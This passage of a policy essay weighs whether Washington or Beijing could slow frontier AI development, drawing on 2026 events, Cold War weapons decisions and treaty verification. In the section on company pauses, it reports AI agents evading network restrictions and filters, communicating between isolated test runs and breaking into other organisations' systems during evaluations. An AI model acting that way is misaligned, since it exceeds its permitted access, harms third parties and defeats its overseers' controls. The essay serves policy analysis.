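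Both figures probably overstate what a slowdown would cost. The CSIS category includes ordinary computers and software. Some of the money, workers and electricity that now go to data centres would have gone to other projects. If the Chinese team did not subtract imported chips, which add nothing to American output, the real contribution is smaller than 1.3 points. Existing data centres would also keep running if capability research slowed. Still, no president would want to risk a bad reaction from investors.

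Antitrust law also discourages companies from slowing down together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement when their leaders publicly endorsed his proposal. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees that mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

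According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to competitors deciding among themselves to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for rules. Their case has an obvious weakness, since the only firm commitment made that day was to let in outside evaluators, which does not reduce anyone's output. But a company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damages, so even a weak case may make lawyers nervous about the next meeting.

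Washington could remove this obstacle. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei's request for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would not require the government to take part.

US states also limit Washington's control. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a series of state laws that require AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois requires safety audits, and California has created a process for approving AI auditors. These laws add work before a release, but none of the requirements listed in the briefing limits how fast a company may advance its AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

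Shortages of electricity and memory chips limit a government's ability to speed up AI development, but would not prevent it from slowing development down. Chan cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double their use in 2024. Washington can shorten the wait for permits, but it cannot quickly produce transformers and transmission lines. South Korean companies make most high-bandwidth memory, so Washington cannot order them to make more.

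### What Washington has already stopped

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can act against a single model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, the government ordered it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers the same day.

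The US government's restrictions on Anthropic were the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government needed no new legislation because export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic chose to suspend access for all users rather than try to sort them by nationality.

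The dispute began when Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic answered that the researchers had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. This account comes from *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article by DeepLearning.AI, whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

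The order took a leading model away from its users for 19 days, but it did not stop Anthropic from training others. If the ban on foreign employees had lasted, it might have slowed the company's research, since American laboratories employ many researchers from abroad. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, so a president who tried to use them to limit how fast an American company trains models for American customers would probably have to defend that in court.

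Washington's other tools have had less effect on pace, or nobody has tried them for this purpose:

- **Procurement.** In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and its partners could no longer use Anthropic's products. Anthropic still released new frontier models that spring and kept signing compute agreements, so losing one large customer did not slow it much.
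- **Licensing.** In June the president ordered a voluntary system for government review of frontier models before release. DeepLearning.AI describes the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models that followed as mandatory. After what happened to Fable 5, a company might not see much difference. A compulsory licence for training would be a stronger tool, but it would almost certainly need an act of Congress.
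- **Emergency powers.** In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A duty to report is also a long way from an order to stop.
- **Liability.** Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Large damages would make companies more careful before they released a model. They would do less about a model that a company used only for its own research.

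Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require strong internal risk management and outside evaluation. The Straits Times judged in September that Congress was too divided to pass major AI safety legislation before a serious incident.

### The refusal and the accord

President Trump has so far refused to use these powers to slow AI development. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. On 26 September, just after a summit with Xi Jinping, he said they wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He also compared their fears to warnings about global warming, which he calls a hoax.

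Amodei thinks a large lead would allow a slowdown, while Trump treats it as a reason to continue. If Trump refuses to slow down whether China is close or far behind, China's position does not explain his refusal very well, and a larger lead would be unlikely to change his mind.

Three days later Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document. The companies agreed to four things:

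1. controls to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and to keep them from hacking other systems;
2. an internal team to check that the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

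None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also names no common auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that those meetings could lead to more antitrust claims.

Twelve days before the signing, Karpf explained why he expects voluntary oversight to fail. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it and the supervisors can call on heavy fines. An evaluator whom an AI company lets in by choice has neither legal backing nor the threat of fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator will eventually apply for a job at the company if its employees earn five times as much.

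Rosenbacke and colleagues agree that outside evaluators can currently only look and warn. But they note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks, and that binding law came later. The accord allows for the same development, saying that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time".

The administration has since created two new bodies but added no limits on AI development. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials and gave it 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate prosecutions, protect American technology from foreign misuse, and advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome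 regulation".

Trump restated his position in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports differ on a key word. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he opposes any form of "robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he opposes "globalist regulation". If the second version is right, he ruled out only international rules and could still accept strict American ones. His record since September fits the first version better, at least for American companies.

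### When the companies stopped themselves

The companies, unlike the government, stopped some training in 2026, first after the attack on Hugging Face. Between May and July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's agents got round network restrictions, communicated between test runs meant to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers had noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

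In response, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had evaded a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted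 limits in internal tests.

| When (2026) | Who decided | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | US government | Foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic then cut off everyone) | 19 days for Fable 5 |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks |
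| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| By November | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

The government stopped the use of a model, but only the companies stopped training, and no regulator ordered any of their pauses. Washington may have influenced the companies indirectly, since a company whose agents have broken into other people's systems has reason to fear prosecutors and regulators. But each company decided what to stop and when to resume.

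Rivals do not seem to have gained much. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, so it kept its place at the frontier despite the August pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, just as OpenAI's second round of trouble began, but must have trained the model earlier. China did not visibly catch up either. Epoch's estimates of its lag were about the same in late November as in May.

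Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a company that pauses while others continue could lose years of work. A pause of a few weeks does not have that effect, but these are easy cases. The two leading American companies were repairing similar faults at about the same time, so neither was working at full speed while the other paused. They were also responding to break-ins that had already happened. A company that stopped for a year because of a danger nobody had yet seen would find it harder to justify the pause to investors, and would give its rivals much more time.

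### How Beijing directs its developers

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require Chinese companies to assess the security of any public generative AI service that could influence public opinion and to register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator can therefore delay the launch of a chatbot. But the rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they give the regulator very little power over training.

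Newer rules on AI services that imitate people, such as artificial companions, took effect on 15 July 2026. Before then, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their human-like custom agents. The decision by two of the country's largest technology companies to withdraw products to comply shows how much influence Beijing has over what they sell. It is weaker evidence of influence over the pace of AI development, since a company can drop a companion app and keep training better models.

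Beijing can control the pace of AI development most directly through chip purchases, because chips are the input Chinese developers most lack. When it discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H200, it accepted slower AI development to help Chinese chipmakers. It could also accept a slowdown for the sake of safety if it thought the danger great enough.

Beijing can also stop a company without much legal process. In November 2020, regulators halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. No American agency could do that so quickly to a healthy company, and founders of Chinese AI companies know about the case.

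Local governments limit Beijing's control over AI development. CSIS reports that about 80 percent of the competition for state support takes place at the local level, and that subsidies usually go to whole industries rather than chosen companies. Cities and provinces then compete to build up their own firms. In electric cars, this competition helped reduce total profits by a third between 2017 and 2024, and the central government is now investigating excessive price competition in subsidised industries. If Beijing wanted AI developers to slow down, a city that had spent heavily on a local laboratory would have a reason to protect it.

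Chinese companies also do some of their computing in other countries. Beijing can punish the parent company if it learns of forbidden work there, but it cannot send officials to check.

Open release also limits government control. Washington could take Fable 5 off the market in an evening because the model ran on servers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. Beijing could forbid future releases of open-weight models, but nobody can withdraw a Chinese model that has already been released this way, because anyone who has downloaded it can keep using and improving it. Chan notes that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face.

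The compute shortage also limits Beijing's ability to speed up AI development. The government can tell developers to catch up and give them money, but it cannot supply chips that Huawei is unable to make.

### Which government could slow down faster?

Slowing AI development at home would be easier in practice for the US government than for China's. A few companies build the American frontier models, and they depend on very large data centres that are hard to hide. More of China's computing is spread over smaller sites, and part of it is abroad.

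Beijing would face fewer political and legal obstacles than Washington. It would not need a vote in the legislature, and Chinese courts would be unlikely to block an order from the party leadership. It would also risk less growth, if the estimates of 0.4 percentage points for China and 1.3 for the United States are roughly right. American companies and their investors could challenge an order in court, lobby Congress to overturn it, or wait for a new president. They would have strong reasons to try, given how much they have already spent.

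Beijing could therefore probably stop large training runs faster than Washington, and keep the order in place more easily. Washington has already shown that it can withdraw a particular model from use within a few hours. An American slowdown would still affect the frontier more than a Chinese one, because American companies build the most capable models and Chinese companies learn from them.

This comparison assumes that each government would have to force its companies to slow down. The United States may not have to at first, since the heads of four leading developers have publicly supported a slower pace. The president could begin by granting the antitrust waiver that Amodei requested, which would let the developers discuss safety limits without fearing another lawsuit. They might not agree on anything, and some might break an agreement if they reached one. But the government would give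 up very little by granting a waiver, and it could still issue orders later.

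## Did leading states hold back in earlier weapons races?

American presidents had more control over Cold War weapons than they have over AI, because the government paid for the weapons and decided what to build. Between 1949 and 1972, when the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in most military technology, presidents made three decisions relevant to today's arguments about restraint, two to race and one to stop.

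### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

In September 1949 President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon then known as the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb would use an atomic bomb to start fusion in deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Its designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium.

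The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start an all-out programme to build the hydrogen bomb. All eight members who attended advised against it, although they gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. They thought it would mainly kill civilians, and that America's atomic bombs were already an adequate answer to a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join the United States in pledging not to build it. They argued that such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect a test.

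The committee wanted to change the direction of the American programme without slowing it down or disarming the United States. In the same report, it recommended intensifying work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and studying how to produce more fissionable material.

The Atomic Energy Commission opposed building the hydrogen bomb by three votes to two. *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission to President Truman* (Lilienthal, 1949) shows that both sides accepted that the Soviet Union could probably build the bomb about as fast as the United States, but disagreed about how to respond. Henry Smyth preferred to decide against building it at first, because that decision would be easier to reverse than a crash programme. Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls and build the bomb if that failed.

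Strauss thought a refusal would be hard to reverse. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he warned that Soviet leaders would not believe an American renunciation and might see a later reversal during a crisis as a sign of hostile intent. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called a Soviet monopoly on the weapon "intolerable" and said that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it.

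On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control of atomic energy (Truman, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*). According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who worked on the decision, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and concluded that he had no choice. He also faced pressure from Congress, where the committee on atomic energy was preparing to act. But he could have made Moscow an offer first, and he never tried Dean's secret approach.

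### Would American restraint have stopped Soviet work?

Soviet research on the hydrogen bomb began years before Truman's decision, partly in response to reports of American work. German Goncharov, a Russian weapons scientist, traces its origins in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction* (1997). Soviet intelligence obtained details of an American design in September 1945. A month later, after *The Times* of London reported that much bigger bombs were possible, the Soviet leadership sent a physicist to question Niels Bohr, who dismissed the idea. Soviet theorists nevertheless began studying it in June 1946.

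The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014) attributes the Soviet decision to prioritize the hydrogen bomb to the successful Soviet atomic test in August 1949. However, the Soviet government issued its main order to build a hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The announcement may have made the work more urgent, but Moscow already had its own reasons to continue.

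Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness to exploit. The historian David Holloway held a similar view of the earlier atomic bomb. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), he told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Truman had been open with him about the American one, though openness might have reduced later mistrust.

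Holloway's account also suggests that seeing a weapon work can affect a rival more than knowing it is possible. In October 1941 Soviet spies obtained a British report concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible, but the Soviet government did nothing with it at first. Two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

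The hydrogen bomb race was close despite what Goncharov describes as a four-year American head start:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| First large thermonuclear test | November 1952, 10 megatons, too bulky to use as a weapon | August 1953, almost half a megaton, small enough for an aircraft |
| First test of the modern two-stage design | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| First two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 |

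Part of the head start was worth little because American scientists had spent years on a design that did not work. They found a workable one only in early 1951, a year after Truman committed the country to building the hydrogen bomb. The physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller disagreed about how much the Soviet Union could have learned from the spy Klaus Fuchs. According to Physics Today, Bethe argued that the early American ideas would have led Soviet scientists to the same failure, while Teller thought the Soviets could have modified them and got much further.

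Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975) that Oppenheimer's committee had been largely right. He argued that the United States could have waited without serious danger because it had so many atomic bombs. In November 1952 it also tested a fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, roughly as powerful as the first Soviet thermonuclear bomb.

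The United States took 33 months from Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb to its first full test. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken equally long, it would have tested a two-stage bomb in about May 1956, roughly six months after the Soviet Union. It would have needed more time to make one that an aircraft could carry. But the Soviet Union might have been slower without an American test to show that such a bomb was possible.

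The danger of waiting therefore looks small in hindsight, but Truman could not have known that. The Soviets had already tested their first atomic bomb sooner than most Americans expected, although Holloway notes that Moscow had planned it for 1947 and considered it late. York's argument better supports the claim that waiting would have carried little risk than the claim that it would have stopped the Soviet programme.

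### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the satellite Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within two or three years of deploying its first. Many politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour.

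The agencies then lowered their figures repeatedly:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force: 200; CIA: 150; Army and Navy: 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later evidence | About 4 |

Analysts had little direct evidence of Soviet missile bases, so they made the early forecasts largely from what Soviet factories could produce. They assumed that a rival able to build hundreds of missiles would do so. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union before Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about his missiles, which made the high estimates easier to believe. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge, slow to prepare and expensive to base, so his government built few and waited for a better model.

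The dissenting estimates also matched each service's interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave the highest Soviet numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funding, gave the lowest.

American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and a year later the agencies had enough evidence to settle most of the argument. In the State Department's published version of the September 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate*, they wrote that the Soviet Union could attack the United States mainly with bombers and submarine-launched missiles. The head of Air Force intelligence still expected faster deployment than his colleagues did, according to another published version of the estimate.

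The United States kept expanding its missile force in the 1960s even after it learned that it was ahead of the Soviet Union. Soon after becoming president in 1961, Kennedy sped up production of missile submarines and doubled the capacity for making Minuteman ICBMs. The country eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen and 656 submarine-launched missiles. David Halberstam reported in *The Best and the Brightest* that some White House advisers thought about 450 Minutemen would be enough. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly replied that 950 was the smallest number he could safely take to Congress.

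McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would have built a smaller arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Better information might have limited the build-up before 1961, when Washington was reacting to forecasts of Soviet missiles that mostly did not exist. But the government controlled its own budget, and it kept expanding its forces after it had that information. By then, the armed services, Congress and fear of future Soviet growth were enough to sustain the build-up.

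The United States also made its lead public in October 1961, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric described American nuclear superiority in a speech. The next year, Khrushchev secretly sent missiles to Cuba. Many historians think he was partly trying to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion. A state may feel safer when it learns it is ahead, but announcing the lead can make its rival take greater risks.

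### Biological weapons, 1969–72

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He ordered the destruction of American stocks and limited research to defence, and three months later he extended the ban to toxins.

Nixon could give up biological weapons because they were of little use to him. Germs take time to make people ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and nuclear weapons already deterred attacks on the United States. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Public opinion made the decision easier. Many Americans objected to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a nerve-gas test in Utah had apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968.

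Of the three decisions, this one depended least on what other states did. Nixon controlled the arsenal and thought the country would be better off without it even if others kept theirs. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its own programme. In 1973–74 it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that hid weapons research behind civilian drug and vaccine work. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

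In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation, but Western governments did not learn how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

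American restraint did not stop Soviet work on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union cheated for years without the West knowing the full extent. But the cheating gave it no clear military advantage, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The programme's largest known harm was to Soviet citizens. The harm could have been much worse if the Soviet Union had used the weapons or if a contagious strain had escaped.

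American restraint also failed to convince the Soviet Union. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he believed the United States had a secret programme until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. The United States had destroyed its stocks almost two decades earlier, but Soviet officials had little independent evidence that it had stopped research. This supports Strauss's warning in 1949 that Moscow would not believe an American promise, though it does not show that the Soviet Union would have complied if it had believed one.

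### Where AI differs from these weapons

The Atomic Energy Commission saw no peacetime use for the hydrogen bomb, and germ weapons had none either, so renouncing them would have cost almost nothing in trade. AI is valuable to both economies, so neither country is likely to renounce it as Nixon renounced germ weapons. A closer parallel would be to give up one dangerous use or method of AI while continuing to develop others, as Oppenheimer's committee recommended for nuclear weapons.

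The comparison is also weaker because private companies develop AI. Truman could direct the Atomic Energy Commission, and Nixon could order the military to destroy its biological weapons. A president today would have to persuade or compel private companies to hold back. Some of these companies also gain when China looks threatening, much as the Air Force gained from high estimates of Soviet missiles.

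AI methods and models are easier to copy than bombs. Fuchs could pass on American ideas, but Soviet scientists still had to find a design that worked and produce the materials for it. A stolen AI model needs only chips to run on, and Chinese developers also learn from American models without stealing them. American restraint might therefore slow China more than it would have slowed the Soviet Union, because China would have less to copy and learn from, as well as one less reason to hurry.

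Finally, an AI system could harm its own developers' country without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon. Scientists did consider whether the hydrogen bomb posed a global danger. The Commission warned Truman in a memorandum that perhaps ten explosions might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, although Strauss reported about two weeks later that, according to new studies, it would take many hundreds. But that danger came mainly from using or testing the bomb, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. A state that believes its own AI might escape control has a reason to slow down even if its rival doesn't.

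Visible harm to its own people may not be enough to make a state hold back. After the deaths at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet government hid the cause and built a larger anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. It did not stop, partly because secrecy protected officials from having to explain what had happened. An American company might find an accident harder to hide, but only if outsiders could see what it was doing.

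### Which lessons still apply?

The missile gap is a warning against estimating Chinese AI progress from money, talent or electricity alone. Those figures describe what China might be able to build, but a government also needs evidence of what China is building. Today's analysts have an advantage over those of 1957 because they can download and test many Chinese models, though not the ones that companies keep secret. Even a good estimate will not produce restraint by itself, since Kennedy kept expanding the US missile force after better intelligence showed there was no gap.

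The hydrogen bomb and biological weapons cases suggest that it matters how a leading state could respond if a rival advanced despite its restraint. The United States could rely on atomic bombs in the hydrogen bomb case and on its whole nuclear arsenal in the biological weapons case, so it had time to discover a rival's progress and react. In AI, the main US fallback is its larger supply of chips, which it could move back to capability research if China sped up.

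That reserve helps only if Washington notices a rival's progress in time. Fermi and Rabi expected a rival's bomb test to give a clear warning, but an AI training run produces no explosion to detect, and a follower could catch up within months. Slowing down in AI is therefore riskier than waiting would have been in 1950, unless the leader can see enough of its rival's work to respond before losing its lead.

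## Can the United States and China agree to slow down together?

A leading state that slows down alone has to keep watching its rival, which has not promised to slow down too. If both states agreed to slow down, neither would lose ground to the other, as long as each could verify that the other was complying. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other about serious incidents, but they have not agreed to slow down.

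### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the consultations as candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents.

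*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts of the talks, which differ slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November, while China's State Council called them the "AI Dialogue" and promised it in November. Trump prefers to call AI of every kind "super intelligence", so the American title does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about machines far more intelligent than people.

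Neither account says what counts as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. Australia says an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health-data portal, which might meet neither threshold because it happened in a third country.

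Triolo adds that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Even then, a warning could come late, since OpenAI took about two months to understand what its own agents were doing.

The channel could be most useful after an accident that looks like an attack. If a company lost control of an agent, its government could tell the rival government before it retaliated. The rival would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a government that had attacked on purpose would also have reason to call it an accident.

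### What happened in November?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said in a November speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. News reports up to about 24 November mention no separate session of the dialogue, so the promised exchange may have happened on the sidelines of that visit or may not have happened by then.

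The Americans returned with two announcements and few details. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported Bessent's statement that the presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not indicate what they would contain or when anyone would negotiate them.

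The competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. At the press conference on the guardrails, Trump repeated that whoever wins the race wins. The two presidents may have another chance to explain the guardrails in December, when they are expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

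### How has Beijing responded to calls for a slowdown?

In public remarks at the Washington and Shenzhen summits, Xi said AI must always remain under human control, but he did not call for slower development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported the Washington remarks. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported the Shenzhen remarks, in which he also called for more coordination against safety risks. Trump had written before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, but Xi did not confirm this in his public remarks at either summit.

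The two governments also disagree about who should make the rules. When asked whether the dialogue was enough for global AI governance, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but was willing to keep talking to Washington. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him as asking for "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". For now, an agreement between the two countries is the only kind both might accept.

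Chinese commentators have been more openly suspicious. *Global Times* treated Amodei's proposal, which included tighter chip limits, as an attempt to hold China back. After Shenzhen, Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, told the paper that Washington seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)). Bessent's comments support that reading. But Cui objected to the terms on offer. If Washington proposed a slowdown without new chip limits, Beijing's answer would show whether it also objects to slowing down.

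### What would inspectors need to check?

To rely on an agreement, each government would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were and what they were used for. Secrecy about any of these could make the agreement fail, since Fudenberg and Koh found that even rivals who prefer a slowdown will cheat if they can hide it for long enough.

Newly made chips are the easiest to count because only a few factories produce them, and inspectors at the gates could record every shipment. Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 16 data centres like Huawei's at Horinger. To give an honest total, Beijing would have to reveal how many chips its companies had obtained illegally.

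Satellites can easily find large data centres, but a site with a tenth of Horinger's chips would need only about 17 megawatts and might look like an ordinary factory.

Satellites cannot show what the chips inside a data centre are doing. During a pause in capability research, companies would still serve customers and work on safety, so a data centre would look much the same whether or not its operator was complying. Inspectors would therefore need access to the developer's records. They could check a declared training run by taking saved copies of the model from two points in the run, repeating the training from the first and comparing the result with the second. This would test whether the developer had described that run truthfully, but it would not reveal a second run somewhere else.

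Newer training methods make a slowdown harder to verify. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which is also what it does for customers. Developers can spread that work over several sites more easily than they can spread older kinds of training. Some progress comes from better methods, which researchers can develop with much less compute than a full training run requires.

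Inspections can also reveal secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory might learn methods that would help their own companies catch up. American inspectors in China might learn which buildings to attack if relations broke down.

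### The treaties of 1963 and 1987

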